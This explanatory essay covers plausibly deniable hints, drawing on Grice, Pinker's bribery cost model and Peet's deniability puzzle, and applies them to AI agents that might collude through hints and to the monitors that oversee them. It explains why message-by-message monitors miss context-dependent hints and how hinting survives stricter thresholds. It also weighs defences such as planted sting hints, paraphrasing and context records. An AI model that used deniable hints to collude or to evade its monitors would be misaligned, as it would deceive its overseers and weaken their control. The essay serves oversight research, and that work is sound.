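# Plausibly deniable signaling between AI systems and how monitors can detect it

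## What is a plausibly deniable signal?

A plausibly deniable signal is a message that conveys an intention to one listener but also has an innocent reading that the speaker can claim if challenged. People use such signals to offer bribes, make threats, flirt and negotiate. Philosophers and linguists have studied them for more than half a century as a form of indirect speech. They matter for AI because AI systems now use ordinary language to write to each other and to other AI systems that check their work. The people responsible for those systems try to catch misconduct partly by reading what they write.

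*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) gives a familiar example. A visitor tells a shopkeeper that this is a nice store and that it would be a pity if anything happened to it. The remark's explicit content, or what the words themselves say, is a compliment and a platitude. The shopkeeper understands it as a demand for money backed by a threat. If a police officer asks about the visit later, the visitor can claim to have been admiring the shop.

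Philosophers call the unstated part an *implicature*, meaning what a speaker conveys beyond the literal words and the listener has to infer from context. The British philosopher Paul Grice coined the word, and his *Logic and Conversation* (1975) explains how listeners recover such meanings. Most later work builds on that explanation or disputes it.

### How a listener works out a hint

Grice starts from the observation that conversation is usually a joint effort. The people in it recognise some common purpose, even if only a loose one, and expect each other to contribute what that purpose requires at each point. Grice called this the cooperative principle, and sorted the more specific expectations that go with it, the maxims, into four groups:

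- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding obscurity and ambiguity.

Much the same expectations hold outside conversation. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

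Speakers break the maxims constantly. What interested Grice most was the speaker who breaks one so openly that the listener cannot put it down to carelessness or deceit, which he called flouting. The listener then looks for something the speaker might mean that would make the remark cooperative after all. In Grice's example, A asks B how their friend C is getting on in his job at a bank. B answers that C is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. A can reason like this:

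1. B has told me that C has not been to prison, which on its face has nothing to do with my question.
2. I have no reason to think B has stopped cooperating.
3. The remark would be relevant if B thought C was the sort of person who might steal.
4. B knows I can see this, and has done nothing to stop me thinking it.
5. So B means, or is at least willing to let me think, that C is potentially dishonest.

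Listeners rarely go through the steps consciously. Grice's requirement was only that an argument of this kind could replace the hunch.

To work through the argument, A needs the ordinary meaning of B's words, the maxims, the setting of the remark, and some background knowledge, here about banks and temptation. Both must have all of this, and each must assume that the other has it. The words are often the least informative part. *Conversational Implicatures* (Unger and Buschmeier, 2025) gives an example in which Peter offers Mary coffee and she replies that she doesn't want energizing drinks at this time of day. Her reply doesn't mention coffee, so Peter can understand it as a refusal only by adding his own premise that coffee is an energizing drink.

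Peter could add the premise that cola is energizing too and conclude that Mary probably doesn't want cola, and perhaps doesn't want tea either. Unger and Buschmeier call the refusal of coffee a strong implicature and the conclusions about other drinks weak ones, with a gradual range between them. Grice had already noticed that when several different assumptions would each make a remark cooperative, and the list of them is open-ended, there may be no single thing that the speaker implied. Even the remark about prison could mean that C's colleagues are treacherous. This vagueness helps a speaker who may later have to explain what he meant.

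Some of the account's faults matter for oversight. It assumes cooperation, but adversaries hint at things too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, and the defendant answers that he took his mother to the hospital that day. He implies that he was not at the bank, perhaps to mislead the court. An overseer therefore cannot assume that hints occur only between parties with shared goals.

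Grice's reasoning also leads to inferences that speakers don't intend. A listener who hears "Some athletes smoke" normally concludes that not all athletes do, because the speaker would otherwise have made the stronger claim. But "Several athletes smoke" is also a stronger claim, and nobody concludes that it is false, although the same logic says they should. Human listeners can tell which hints are intended because they already know how people talk. A program that applied Grice's reasoning mechanically to every message would flag many hints that no one sent.

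### Cancellability and nondetachability

An implicature is cancellable, meaning that the speaker can withdraw it without contradicting what he or she said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* illustrates this with a passer-by who tells a driver low on gas that there is a station around the corner. The driver infers that the station is open, since the remark would otherwise be no help. The passer-by can cancel that inference without contradiction by adding "but I don't know whether it is open". Logical consequences can't be cancelled this way, so adding "but there is no station around the corner" would contradict the original statement.

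Context alone can cancel an implicature. For example, "Some athletes smoke" does not suggest that others abstain if everyone present can tell that the speaker knows about only a few athletes. Because the same sentence can carry an implicature on one occasion and not on another, a list of suspicious sentences would be unreliable.

Plausible deniability is a speaker's ability to disown an intended meaning because an innocent reading cannot be ruled out. Cancellability is necessary for this but not sufficient. The visitor to the shop can always insist, without contradicting himself, that he only meant to praise the place, but the shopkeeper need not believe him. Camp argues in *Just saying, just kidding* that speaking "off record" gives speakers significant but limited protection, because others can hold them to a hint when every reasonable interpretation of their words commits them to it. In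 *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, Peet (2024) addresses how a hint can be obvious and still deniable by distinguishing justified confidence about what a speaker intended from knowledge of it.

Nondetachability is the property that most conversational implicatures survive rewording, because they depend on what the speaker says rather than how they say it. Grice imagines a teacher writing a reference for a student who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter praises only the student's English and regular attendance at tutorials, so any reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. If a secretary rewrote the letter to describe a fluent writer who seldom missed a class, it would still imply this, because the implication comes from what the teacher left out.

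Some implicatures do depend on the exact wording. A reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to the score of a song is insulting the performance, and an editor who changes this to "sang" removes the insult. Grice allowed for such exceptions, which exploit the maxims of manner, but they are a minority. So if an overseer has software paraphrase every message before delivering it, the paraphrasing will remove whatever depends on the exact wording and leave most hints intact.

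### Codes, coincidences and lies

Overseers may easily confuse deniable signals with other kinds of concealment, and the differences decide what evidence is worth looking for.

Steganography means hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one, usually with a code that the sender and receiver share. If two people have agreed that any mention of rain means "go ahead", an outsider who hears them discuss the weather can't infer the message from relevance and background knowledge, because only their agreement links rain to going ahead. A hint needs no such agreement, and a perceptive stranger with the right background could work it out.

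Grice describes an intermediate case in which two adults talking in front of a child choose obscure words, hoping the child will miss the point. This protects them only until the child understands. A deniable signal can still protect the speaker after the listener understands it, because the listener cannot prove that interpretation.

Tacit coordination occurs when two parties match their behaviour without exchanging any message. Two friends who lose each other in a crowd may both walk back to the entrance, each guessing that the other will. A search of their phones would find no message arranging this, because neither of them sent one.

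Lying requires a false statement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. If she does not have to work, she has lied. If she does but plans to go anyway, she has misled Alan with a true statement. A deniable signal can be honest in both what it says and what it implies. When a visitor threatens a store owner by remarking that the store is nice, the store is nice and the visitor does intend to damage it unless the owner pays, so fact-checking the remark would turn up nothing wrong.

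| | What it needs | What an overseer would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| Deniable signal | Shared context | The background that turns an innocent remark into a message, and grounds for thinking the speaker relied on it |
| Steganographic code | A shared key | The key, or traces of the code in the text |
| Tacit coordination | No message | Matching behaviour that chance and independent good reasons do not explain |
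| Plain lie | A false statement | The truth, and evidence that the speaker knew it |

The categories can blur over time. A metaphor starts as something one speaker means on one occasion, but it can become a dictionary meaning if enough people adopt it, as "virus" did for a type of computer program within a few decades. Similarly, two parties who hint at the same thing often enough could develop something close to a code without ever explicitly agreeing on one.

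### Agents, reviewers and monitors

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools. Agents often work in teams and pass each other instructions, results and requests in plain English. They also commonly submit their work to a second model, which approves it or sends it back. Developers supervise these systems with a monitor, which is a person, program or model that reviews an AI system's messages, actions or internal states for misconduct. They want the monitor to catch collusion, among other things. Agents collude when they act together toward an end their overseers did not intend and would not permit. They could in principle do this through hints, codes or lies, or coordinate with no messages at all.

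A reviewing model is both the audience for the agent's message and the guard against misconduct, like a police officer to whom a driver hints at a bribe. In the cost model of Pinker and colleagues, hinting is worthwhile because the driver does not know whether the officer is honest.

Suppose the monitor is a program or model that checks each message against descriptions of things agents must not write, such as a threat or a proposal to falsify a test result. A hint passes because its explicit content matches none of these descriptions. Working out the implicature takes the meanings of the words, a grasp of conversational norms, and the context. The monitor has the word meanings, and one built on a language model also has some grasp of the norms. But it may lack the context, including the agents' earlier exchanges, the task each agent is working on, and the files both have read. A monitor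 that reads one message at a time is like a passer-by who overhears the compliment about the shop without knowing that the visitor gave the same compliment next door a week before the fire.

Even with access to the context, a model could miss the meaning by reading the message literally. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that many language models still read messages literally when meaning depended on context, although some of the strongest approached human level on selected tests. Smaller models tended to do worse, which matters to anyone who chooses a small monitor to save money. The paper studies users who want the model to understand them, as when someone makes an indirect request, whereas a monitor has to recover a meaning intended for someone else.

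### How to score a monitor

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The base rate is how common misconduct is among all cases reviewed. The share of the monitor's alarms that are false depends on both. In an invented example, a monitor reviews 100,000 messages, and 100 of them carry an illicit hint, a base rate of 0.1%. The monitor catches 90 of those 100 and has a false-positive rate of 1%, so it also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent messages. About eleven in every twelve alarms are therefore false.

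Most automated monitors score each case, and the overseer chooses an action threshold, the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more innocent messages. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the monitor scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the base rate of misconduct, so when misconduct is rare, most of the alarms from a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 can still be false.

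The AUROC also depends heavily on which innocent cases the test includes. Pinker and colleagues point out that some honest drivers make the same remarks that others use as veiled bribes, and that this is part of what makes a remark indirect. A monitor for hints has to distinguish a guilty message from an innocent one that may match it word for word, and an AUROC measured against bland status reports would be little evidence that it can.

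## When does a speaker gain by hinting?

Hinting takes more effort than a plain statement, and the listener may miss the point. To explain why people hint anyway, Pinker and colleagues modeled a driver who is thinking of bribing a police officer. In their model, a speaker gains by hinting when he doesn't know whether the listener is a willing accomplice or an enforcer, and the enforcer needs stronger evidence than the accomplice does before acting. Overseers have some control over how much evidence they require, and the model suggests that requiring more can give speakers more reason to hint.

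### The driver and the officer

An officer stops a driver for running a red light. The driver would rather pay a bribe than a ticket. A corrupt officer would take the money, but an honest one would arrest him for offering it, and the driver can't tell which kind he is facing. The economist Thomas Schelling called this an identification problem. The model describes it with five quantities:

- *q* is the share of officers who are honest.
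- *c₀* is the cost of the bribe.
- *c₁* is the cost of the ticket. It must be higher than the bribe, or bribing would never pay.
- *c₂* is the cost of an arrest for bribery. It must be higher than the ticket, or bribing would always be worth a try.
- *d* is the directness of what the driver says, from 0 for silence to 1 for an explicit offer.

How direct a remark is depends on how many ways it can be read and how many of those readings amount to a bribe. A driver who offers a specific sum to be let go is being as direct as possible. Asking whether there is some way to take care of the ticket here is less direct, and promising to drive more carefully is vaguer still.

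Each kind of officer also has a decision function, which gives the probability that he treats a remark of directness *d* as a bribe and acts on it. Call it *H(d)* for honest officers, who act by making an arrest, and *C(d)* for corrupt ones, who act by taking the money. An officer who doesn't act writes the ticket. The driver's expected cost, *y*, is then:

*y* = *q* × (*c₂* × *H(d)* + *c₁* × (1 − *H(d)*)) + (1 − *q*) × (*c₀* × *C(d)* + *c₁* × (1 − *C(d)*))

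The first half is the driver's average cost with an honest officer, multiplied by the chance of meeting one, and the second half is the same calculation for a corrupt officer.

In the simplest version both functions are steps. Each officer has an action threshold, ignores every remark below it and acts on every remark above it. If the corrupt officer's threshold is the lower of the two, there are three cases:

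- Below both thresholds nobody acts, and *y* = *c₁*.
- Between the thresholds the corrupt officer takes the bribe and the honest one writes a ticket, so *y* = *q* × *c₁* + (1 − *q*) × *c₀*.
- Above both thresholds the honest officer makes an arrest, so *y* = *q* × *c₂* + (1 − *q*) × *c₀*.

Suppose that half of all officers are honest, a bribe costs $50, a ticket $200 and an arrest $2,000.

| What the driver does | Cost with an honest officer | Cost with a corrupt officer | Expected cost |
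|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Hints, between the thresholds | $200 | $50 | $125 |
| Offers openly | $2,000 | $50 | $1,025 |

The hint is cheapest because it lets the driver bribe a corrupt officer without risking a bribery penalty from an honest one. Even if 99 in 100 officers were honest, a hint would cost $198.50 on average, against $200 for silence. The gain is tiny, but so is the risk, since an honest officer does nothing about a hint between the thresholds.

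The penalty for bribery, *c₂*, doesn't appear in the middle case. Doubling it to $4,000 would raise the cost of an open offer to $2,025 and leave the cost of a hint at $125.

### Why the thresholds have to differ

Now suppose that both kinds of officer share one linear decision function, so that a remark of directness 0.3 has a 30% chance of provoking action from either. The driver's expected cost then changes linearly with directness, so it is lowest at one of the two extremes. The driver should therefore either say nothing or make an open offer.

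Silence is better than an open offer only if *q* is above (*c₁* − *c₀*) / (*c₂* − *c₀*), which is 150/1,950, or about 7.7%, in the example. Half of the officers are honest (*q* = 0.5), so the driver should keep quiet. A remark of directness 0.5 would cost him $612.50 on average, halfway between the average costs of silence and an open offer.

Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, point out that hinting is never the best choice if both kinds of officer use the same decision function, whether or not that function is linear. The driver's wording affects his costs only by changing the probability that the officer acts. If that probability is always the same for both kinds of officer, no wording can appeal to one without equally alarming the other.

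Lee and Pinker describe the difference between a corrupt police officer and an honest one in terms of how certain each must be before acting. The corrupt officer might want to be 80% sure that a remark is a bribe before he takes cash from a driver's open wallet, while the honest one might want to be 99% sure before he makes an arrest. The driver should then choose words that leave the listener between 80% and 99% sure. Both officers can understand such a remark equally well, but only the corrupt one will act on it.

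*The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts* (Pinker, 2007) explains why an honest officer would wait for more certainty before making an arrest. An arrest leads to a conviction if the driver meant a bribe, but if he didn't, it is a false arrest and can bring a lawsuit. The officer therefore has to consider how many honest drivers say the same thing, and that number varies from place to place. When the philosopher Marilynn Johnson presented her work on this example at a conference in Dubrovnik, a professor who lived in Mexico couldn't see how an offer to settle a ticket on the spot could be anything except a bribe. In the United States, the rules for paying tickets differ by state, and some drivers are confused about them.

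Real thresholds are unlikely to be sharp, but Pinker and colleagues note that smooth curves give the same result over a wide range of values, provided that honest officers are less likely to act than corrupt ones over some stretch of directness. The size of the difference also matters. Rearranging the formula shows that a hint beats silence only when *q* × *H(d)* × (*c₂* − *c₁*) is smaller than (1 − *q*) × *C(d)* × (*c₁* − *c₀*). In the example, arrests are so expensive that 900 × *H(d)* has to be smaller than 75 × *C(d)*, so honest officers must be less than one-twelfth as likely to act on the hint as corrupt ones.

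The driver can also hint more directly by degrees. Pinker and colleagues suggest that he can start with a comment on the weather, apologise, express admiration for the police, and then wonder aloud about avoiding the paperwork, watching the officer's reaction at each step. If corrupt officers have a lower threshold than honest ones, a driver who proceeds slowly enough will reach the lower threshold first, even if he doesn't know where it is.

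### What an overseer can change

An overseer can try to make hinting unprofitable by lowering the honest officer's threshold for arrest, but if thresholds are sharp, a small reduction achieves little. If the honest officer arrests at 90% certainty instead of 99%, the driver can aim for 85% and lose nothing. The gap between the two officers' thresholds closes only when the honest officer's falls to the corrupt officer's, which is 80% in Lee and Pinker's illustration. If the honest officer's estimates are accurate, one in five of the drivers he arrests at 80% certainty will be innocent.

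An honest officer could also act on only some of the hints. If honest officers arrested one in ten of the drivers who hinted, and corrupt officers accepted every time, the hint in the example would cost $215 and the driver would do better to stay silent. Fewer innocent drivers would be arrested, but each arrest would still cost the driver $2,000 for an innocent remark. The size of the penalty, *c₂*, would also matter again, because raising it deters hints only if some of them lead to arrests.

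The gap also depends on how willing corrupt officers are to act on a hint. According to Pinker and colleagues, that willingness depends partly on the chance of being caught in a sting. If officers know that some hinting drivers are investigators, the corrupt ones will want clearer offers, and drivers will have to speak more directly to bribe them. That narrows the gap without anyone arresting an innocent driver. An overseer of AI systems could similarly send planted hints to the models that review other models' work and check which reviewers act on them.

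Making more of the reviewers honest also helps, but only by reducing the average gain from a hint, which is (1 − *q*) × (*c₁* − *c₀*) in the step version. It doesn't make hinting worse for the speaker than silence, so a speaker with nothing to lose may as well keep trying until he finds a corrupt reviewer.

The model assumes that a speaker chooses the words with the lowest expected loss. An AI agent might do that, or it might hint because it learned to write like people who hint. We can't tell which from the model, which only describes what an agent would gain by hinting if it did weigh expected losses. There is some direct evidence that people choose their words this way.

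### Do people hint strategically?

Lee and Pinker asked Harvard students to imagine driving through a fictional former Soviet republic where police officers falsely accuse travellers of speeding. The eight counties on the route differed in the share of honest officers, from none to all, and in the price of a ticket, which was either two or nine times the bribe. The fine for attempted bribery was always ten times the bribe. In each county, students divided 100 points among four possible replies, ranging from an open offer of fifty dollars to an apology with no offer. Lee and Pinker analysed the answers of 23 students, after excluding three who gave the same response in at least four trials in a row.

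Students chose vaguer words when more of the officers were honest, and more direct ones when the ticket was expensive. This fits the model, but on its own it isn't strong evidence for the part about thresholds, because drivers should also become more careful as honest officers become more common if all officers share a single decision function.

The students' estimates of how officers would respond are more telling. For each of the three wordings less explicit than an open offer, they thought an honest officer was less likely to make an arrest than a corrupt one was to take the money. They expected that an honest officer would almost always make an arrest after an open offer, and that a corrupt one would almost always accept it. Lee and Pinker had said beforehand that their theory would be false if people who preferred hints did not see this difference.

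The students also hinted more than the model predicts. Even in counties with no honest officers, where an open offer carries no risk, many stayed fairly vague. In a pilot, participants had preferred the vaguest wording so consistently that Lee and Pinker tried to make them less guarded by adding to the story that the traveller had met the officer off duty in a bar the night before. Lee and Pinker suspect that people find it uncomfortable to offer a bribe openly, and that the dollar figures leave this out.

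In another experiment, 31 students read about a driver offering an officer a bribe, a sexual advance, and a professor's veiled threat to a student, each in four wordings, and judged what the characters would think. They expected a jury to be more likely to convict the driver the more directly he had spoken. All but one said the officer would be 100% certain that the open bribe was a bribe. For the most transparent hint, the most common answer was 99%. People evidently treat the difference between 99% and 100% as important, and any theory of deniability has to explain why.

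Lee and Pinker's students thought that a friend who heard about the sexual advance second-hand would be more certain of what the man meant than the woman he had said it to. Lee and Pinker had expected a hint to become less clear as one person repeated it to another. An overseer who reads a conversation afterwards may therefore be quite confident about what a speaker meant, although the experiment does not show that such confidence is justified.

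The threshold difference also appeared where nobody faced a legal penalty. Lee and Pinker asked 83 people online about a woman whose colleague hints that she should come to his apartment. Participants thought she would probably accept if she was attracted to him. For every indirect wording, they thought this was more likely than her taking open offence if she wasn't.

Politeness is a rival explanation for hinting. According to Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, people speak indirectly to avoid imposing on others, and they use the most indirect language for the most delicate requests. Lee and Pinker tested this by asking 114 people online to judge how someone would ask a colleague for help with a statistical analysis. The researchers varied the colleague's seniority, how well the two knew each other and how much time the help would take. They then compared the answers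 with what people expected in the bribe, seduction and threat stories.

| Situation | Share of participants who chose an indirect wording |
|---|---|
| Asking for a favour | 21% to 34%, depending on the version |
| Offering a bribe | 58% |
| Making a threat | 86% |
| Making a sexual advance | 91% |

Even when the favour was large and the colleague was a company founder the speaker barely knew, people mostly expected a deferential but clear request. Yet they rated that situation about as socially delicate as the bribe, and more delicate overall than the threat, so delicacy alone doesn't explain why the other stories produced so many hints. In those stories, the speaker doesn't know how the listener will take the proposal, which is the condition the cost model requires.

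Participants in all of these studies judged imaginary people, and most participants were students or online workers with nothing at stake. *What happens in vagueness* (2025), by Massenkoff, DeScioli, Thomas and Pinker, gets closer to real behaviour by having people play an economic game. One player, the schemer, can work with an accomplice to take money from a third player, the mark. When a fourth player, the cop, was watching, schemers were more likely to send the accomplice a vague message, "Some things are better left unsaid", which usually recruited the accomplice. In a second experiment, schemers wrote their own messages. They were again vaguer when watched, and they still recruited accomplices effectively.

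The message about things left unsaid mentions neither money nor a victim. The accomplice could understand it because both players knew the game and what they could gain from it. The setting favoured hints because the players had one obvious illicit deal to think of. Two agents on a large software project would have many more possible meanings to choose from, so an equally vague message might well fail. But Massenkoff and colleagues show that visible monitoring can change what conspirators write without stopping the conspiracy. An overseer who measured success by the number of explicit proposals would mistake this change for an improvement.

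### Gains without a fine

People often hint about things that are legal. Pinker describes how *Gourmet* magazine sent the writer Bruce Feiler to bribe his way into busy New York restaurants. No one goes to prison for slipping money to a maître d', but Feiler was frightened, and he always made the offer indirectly, for example by asking about a cancellation. He got a table within minutes every time, even at restaurants that had condemned the practice when he phoned anonymously. Pinker explains that the payoffs have the same structure as the driver's, with public embarrassment in place of an arrest. An open offer treats the maître d' as someone who sells tables, when he is supposed to have authority over them.

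Achimova, Franke and Butz (2025), in *The alignment model of indirect communication*, formalise a gentler version of this, in which the only danger is an open disagreement. Their speaker has an opinion and a guess about the listener's opinion, and scores each possible remark on two goals:

total value = *γ* × informative value + (1 − *γ*) × social value

A remark has high informative value if its literal meaning is close to the speaker's own opinion, and high social value if that meaning is close to what the speaker believes the listener thinks. The weight *γ* runs from 0 to 1. The speaker tends to choose remarks with a high total value.

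Achimova and colleagues represent each opinion as a probability distribution along a scale from negative to positive, so someone who is firmly neutral has a narrow distribution and someone with no view has a flat one. In a simulation with *γ* at 0.8, a speaker who loved something but expected the listener to hate it favoured mild or neutral words. When the speaker expected agreement, the most direct statement was the most likely choice.

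In this model, a hint is a compromise between saying what one thinks and saying what the listener wants to hear, so it can be worthwhile even if every listener would respond in the same way. No one has an action threshold, so the explanation differs from the one in the driver's case. It would also call for a different remedy, because lowering an enforcer's threshold would not change the behavior of a speaker who is vague out of tact.

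The model also covers the reply. Suppose Alex calls an election result terrible and Bo answers that it was "decent". In the simulation, Alex should infer a 42% chance that Bo's opinion is strongly positive. If Alex had called the result amazing and Bo had given the same answer, the chance would be only 16%, because Bo would have had no reason to hold back praise. Achimova and colleagues report three behavioural experiments that support the general pattern.

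If speakers gain from being able to deny what they meant, listeners might take this into account when interpreting them. In *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals*, Gotzner and Scontras (2026) tested this with "not happy", which people usually take to mean something close to sad, and "not sad", which they don't take to mean happy. One explanation is that speakers use "not happy" to convey criticism they can later deny. Other explanations are that they want to spare the listener's feelings or that they prefer positive words.

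Gotzner and Scontras ran two preregistered experiments, one for the loophole explanation and one for the politeness explanation, and recruited 60 participants for each. In the loophole experiment, participants learned that one speaker tended to deny what his remarks implied and that another stood by it. They then rated on a seven-point scale what each speaker meant by phrases like "not good". The difference between negated positive words and negated negative words appeared only for the speaker who tended to deny implications. In the politeness experiment, the difference appeared for a speaker protecting his own image but not for one protecting other people's feelings, which is the opposite of what the politeness account predicts.

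This is modest support. In an analysis of all three experiments together, the estimated effect for the loophole speaker was 0.31, with a 95% credible interval that just excluded zero (0.01 to 0.61). For a speaker who was always positive, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval that just included zero. The two estimates are too similar to provide much evidence about which motive is at work.

The same study showed more clearly that participants read less into the loophole speaker's remarks overall. A reputation for denying hints apparently makes them harder to get across. The driver in the cost model avoids this problem because he meets each officer only once, but agents that work together repeatedly may not.

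### Does Grice's account already cover this?

Pinker presents the cost model as a correction to Grice's cooperative principle. He complains that Grice said little about why anyone would imply something instead of just saying it. He also argues that Grice and the politeness theorists assume the speaker and hearer are working in harmony, whereas the driver chooses his words to stop the honest officer from enforcing the law. Pinker and colleagues add that people whose interests coincided completely could communicate in efficient whispers, while people whose interests were entirely opposed would probably end up in a shouting match. Elaborate hints suit people whose interests are partly shared and partly opposed.

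Johnson (2016), in *Cooperation with Multiple Audiences*, replies that this misreads Grice. Grice required only that people in a conversation share some immediate aim, and said explicitly that their ultimate aims could conflict. His example was two people who mend a car together while each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Johnson therefore distinguishes communicative cooperation from ultimate cooperation, and says Grice's principle requires only the first. A couple quarrelling about where the forks belong cooperate communicatively as long as they answer each other's points and neither walks away, even if one of them wants the drawer tidy in order to find a knife and kill the other.

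Johnson is right about what Grice wrote. The driver wants the officer to recognise what he means, which is enough for Grice's reasoning to work, so the common complaint that the theory can't handle adversaries is too strong. But Pinker's other complaint still stands. Grice's account explains how the officer infers the bribe from the driver's words, but it doesn't predict when a driver will hint, stay silent or name a price. Johnson accepts that it is puzzling why people hint when hinting is inefficient, and that game theory is a good way to approach the question.

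Lee and Pinker also distinguish deniability from cancellability. In the usual textbook examples of a cancelled implicature, the speaker wants every listener to understand the remark the same way. A deniable hint also requires the speaker to have a reason to withdraw the meaning in front of a hostile listener but not a friendly one.

Johnson also proposes changes to the model itself. Pinker's driver has to know that the officer will understand the hint, and that the officer knows a bribery charge would fail in court, which Johnson remarks is a lot to know about someone he has just met. The decision functions also combine understanding the hint and acting on it into a single probability, and Johnson separates them. Her officers are either savvy, and understand the hint, or naive, and take it literally. A savvy honest officer arrests the driver just as he would for an open offer, and a naive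 corrupt officer writes a ticket because he doesn't notice the offer. After an arrest, a savvy jury convicts the driver and a naive one lets him off.

In this version, the driver's protection comes from the jury. Using the earlier numbers, and assuming an acquitted driver still pays the $200 ticket, hinting beats silence only if juries convict in fewer than one in twelve cases. This threshold is the same as before and doesn't depend on how many officers are savvy. Naive officers ignore good and bad offers alike, so they make hints matter less but don't change whether hinting is worthwhile.

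Oversight of AI systems often has a similar second stage, in which a person decides what to do about an alarm the monitor has raised. If that person dismisses nearly every alarm about a hint because an innocent reading is always available, a speaker still gains by hinting, however well the monitor understands language. Making the person stricter won't help if the monitor doesn't understand the hints.

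## How can a hint be obvious and still be deniable?

A person who dismisses an alarm because the message has an innocent reading may still have little doubt about what the speaker meant. Most students in Lee and Pinker's study thought an officer would be 99% certain that a driver's thinly veiled bribe was meant as one. People act on far weaker evidence every day, so it is odd that 1% of doubt should protect the driver.

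### The driver who only wanted to pay his fine

Peet states the problem using a driver called Bassa, whom an officer stops for doing 50 in a 30 zone. Bassa mentions that he has plenty of cash on him and asks whether they could settle the matter now. When the officer reminds him that bribery is illegal, he replies that he only wanted to pay the fine. Three claims about this exchange seem true:

1. Bassa makes it clear to the officer that he is offering a bribe.
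2. The officer is not in a position to hold him responsible for offering one.
3. If it is clear to you that someone has done something wrong, then, other things being equal, you can hold them responsible for it.

At least one of these claims must be false, but each is hard to reject. If Bassa's meaning weren't clear, he would be leaving a lot to chance even with a corrupt officer. If the officer could hold him responsible, she would, since she has nothing to lose and might gain a reputation for integrity. People often hold each other responsible without being certain, and even criminal courts require only proof beyond reasonable doubt.

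Peet answers that "clear" has two senses, which he separates with a well-known puzzle about legal evidence. Suppose 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 10 of them have paid. We know that Mickaël was there, but nothing else about whether he paid. The probability that he gatecrashed is 99%, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that basis. Similarly, you can be almost sure that your ticket in a large lottery will lose, but you don't know it will, because some ticket has to win and you can't rule out yours. A court that convicted everyone at the rodeo on this basis would convict ten innocent people.

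According to Peet, a deniable hint puts the listener in the same position. Listeners interpret a remark partly by guessing how the speaker sees the situation, and usually more than one guess is reasonable. A speaker who wants deniability chooses words that mean one thing on nearly all of those guesses and something else on a few. Some drivers really believe they can pay a speeding fine at the roadside. The officer knows nothing about Bassa, so to her he is like a driver picked at random, who might be one of them. She can be justified in being very confident that he meant a bribe without knowing that he did. Peet's solution assumes that blaming someone requires knowledge, although he thinks a similar account would work if blame required only a justified belief.

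A hint is deniable only if the innocent reading is a real possibility for the particular listener. Peet notes that Bassa would lose his deniability, without changing a word, if the officer knew that he understood the rules on traffic fines. This helps overseers of AI systems, who often have records of what an agent has read and written. If an agent quoted a rule an hour ago, its claim to have misunderstood that rule would be hard to believe.

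A listener who understands a hint may still lack the power to challenge it. Peet describes a powerful executive who stands too close to an intern and makes a lewd remark with a wink. She knows what he means, and nothing he could say would change her mind, but she would suffer for pressing the matter. A colleague with equal power could hold him to account on the same evidence. Peet calls this implausible deniability and sets it aside because his puzzle concerns listeners who lack knowledge, not power.

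### Does the denial itself do the work?

The philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou proposed a rival account in 2023. On views like Peet's, listeners never know what a deniable speaker meant. Dinges and Zakkou object that if much of what people say is deniable, listeners would then often not know what others have told them. They therefore allow that the officer may know at first that Bassa is offering a bribe. On their account, Bassa has deniability if the officer would no longer know this once he denied it.

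They also offer a more general version, in which deniability is relative to an action. For example, the speaker has deniability with respect to an arrest if his denial would make it unreasonable for the officer to treat the bribe as a reason to arrest him. The same remark could be deniable with respect to an arrest but not a warning. This idea is useful for designing monitors, whichever account of deniability is right.

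On this view, a denial can protect a speaker even if nobody finds it plausible. In *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, Berstler discusses a white estate agent who suggests to a Black couple that they might be more comfortable in a "transitional" neighbourhood, then denies that race had anything to do with it. The couple may find the denial outrageous and still not know what she meant.

Dinges and Zakkou distinguish deniability from untouchability. A speaker is untouchable if acting on the hint after a denial would be against the listener's interests, whatever the listener knows. In Berstler's example, Lucy insinuates at a meeting that Michael, a fellow academic she is feuding with, has leaked confidential discussions. Everyone there understands her, but Michael keeps quiet because she controls a grant fund he needs. Untouchability doesn't depend on careful wording. A politician who drunkenly admits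 to taking oil money can become untouchable if her staff offer the only witness a million dollars for his silence, and touchable again if reporters offer him five million to talk.

Peet's most important objection to the rival account is that the officer already expects a denial. Bassa would deny offering a bribe whether he had offered one or had only wanted to pay the fine. If guilty and innocent drivers are equally likely to deny it, odds of 99 to 1 that he offered a bribe are still 99 to 1 after the denial. It is hard to see how the officer could lose her knowledge by hearing a denial she expected. Another objection is that if she did know at the start, and a denial would take that knowledge away, she would be wise to arrest Bassa before he could speak. Peet accepts that this last objection doesn't apply to the version about reasons for action.

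Peet's other objections are counterexamples. Adam says that an Italian restaurant is good, hears that it is terrible, and claims that by "good" he meant nearby. His friend Stefano trusts him so blindly that he believes this, so the denial works even though it isn't plausible. In the opposite case, Yoshiyuki drops a perfectly deniable hint about a friend's love life, but he is such a nervous liar that he would give himself away if anyone asked. Dinges and Zakkou consider amendments to handle such cases, such as counting only competent denials. Peet replies that for each amendment there is a stranger counterexample.

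The argument from expected denials seems right for Bassa. It is weaker when the speaker gives an explanation that the listener hadn't considered, and Peet acknowledges that a skilful denial can make a far-fetched possibility worth considering. An overseer who questions an AI agent should therefore learn almost nothing from a bare denial, since guilty and innocent agents would both give one. A specific explanation is more useful because the overseer can check it.

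### Things that everyone knows and nobody may mention

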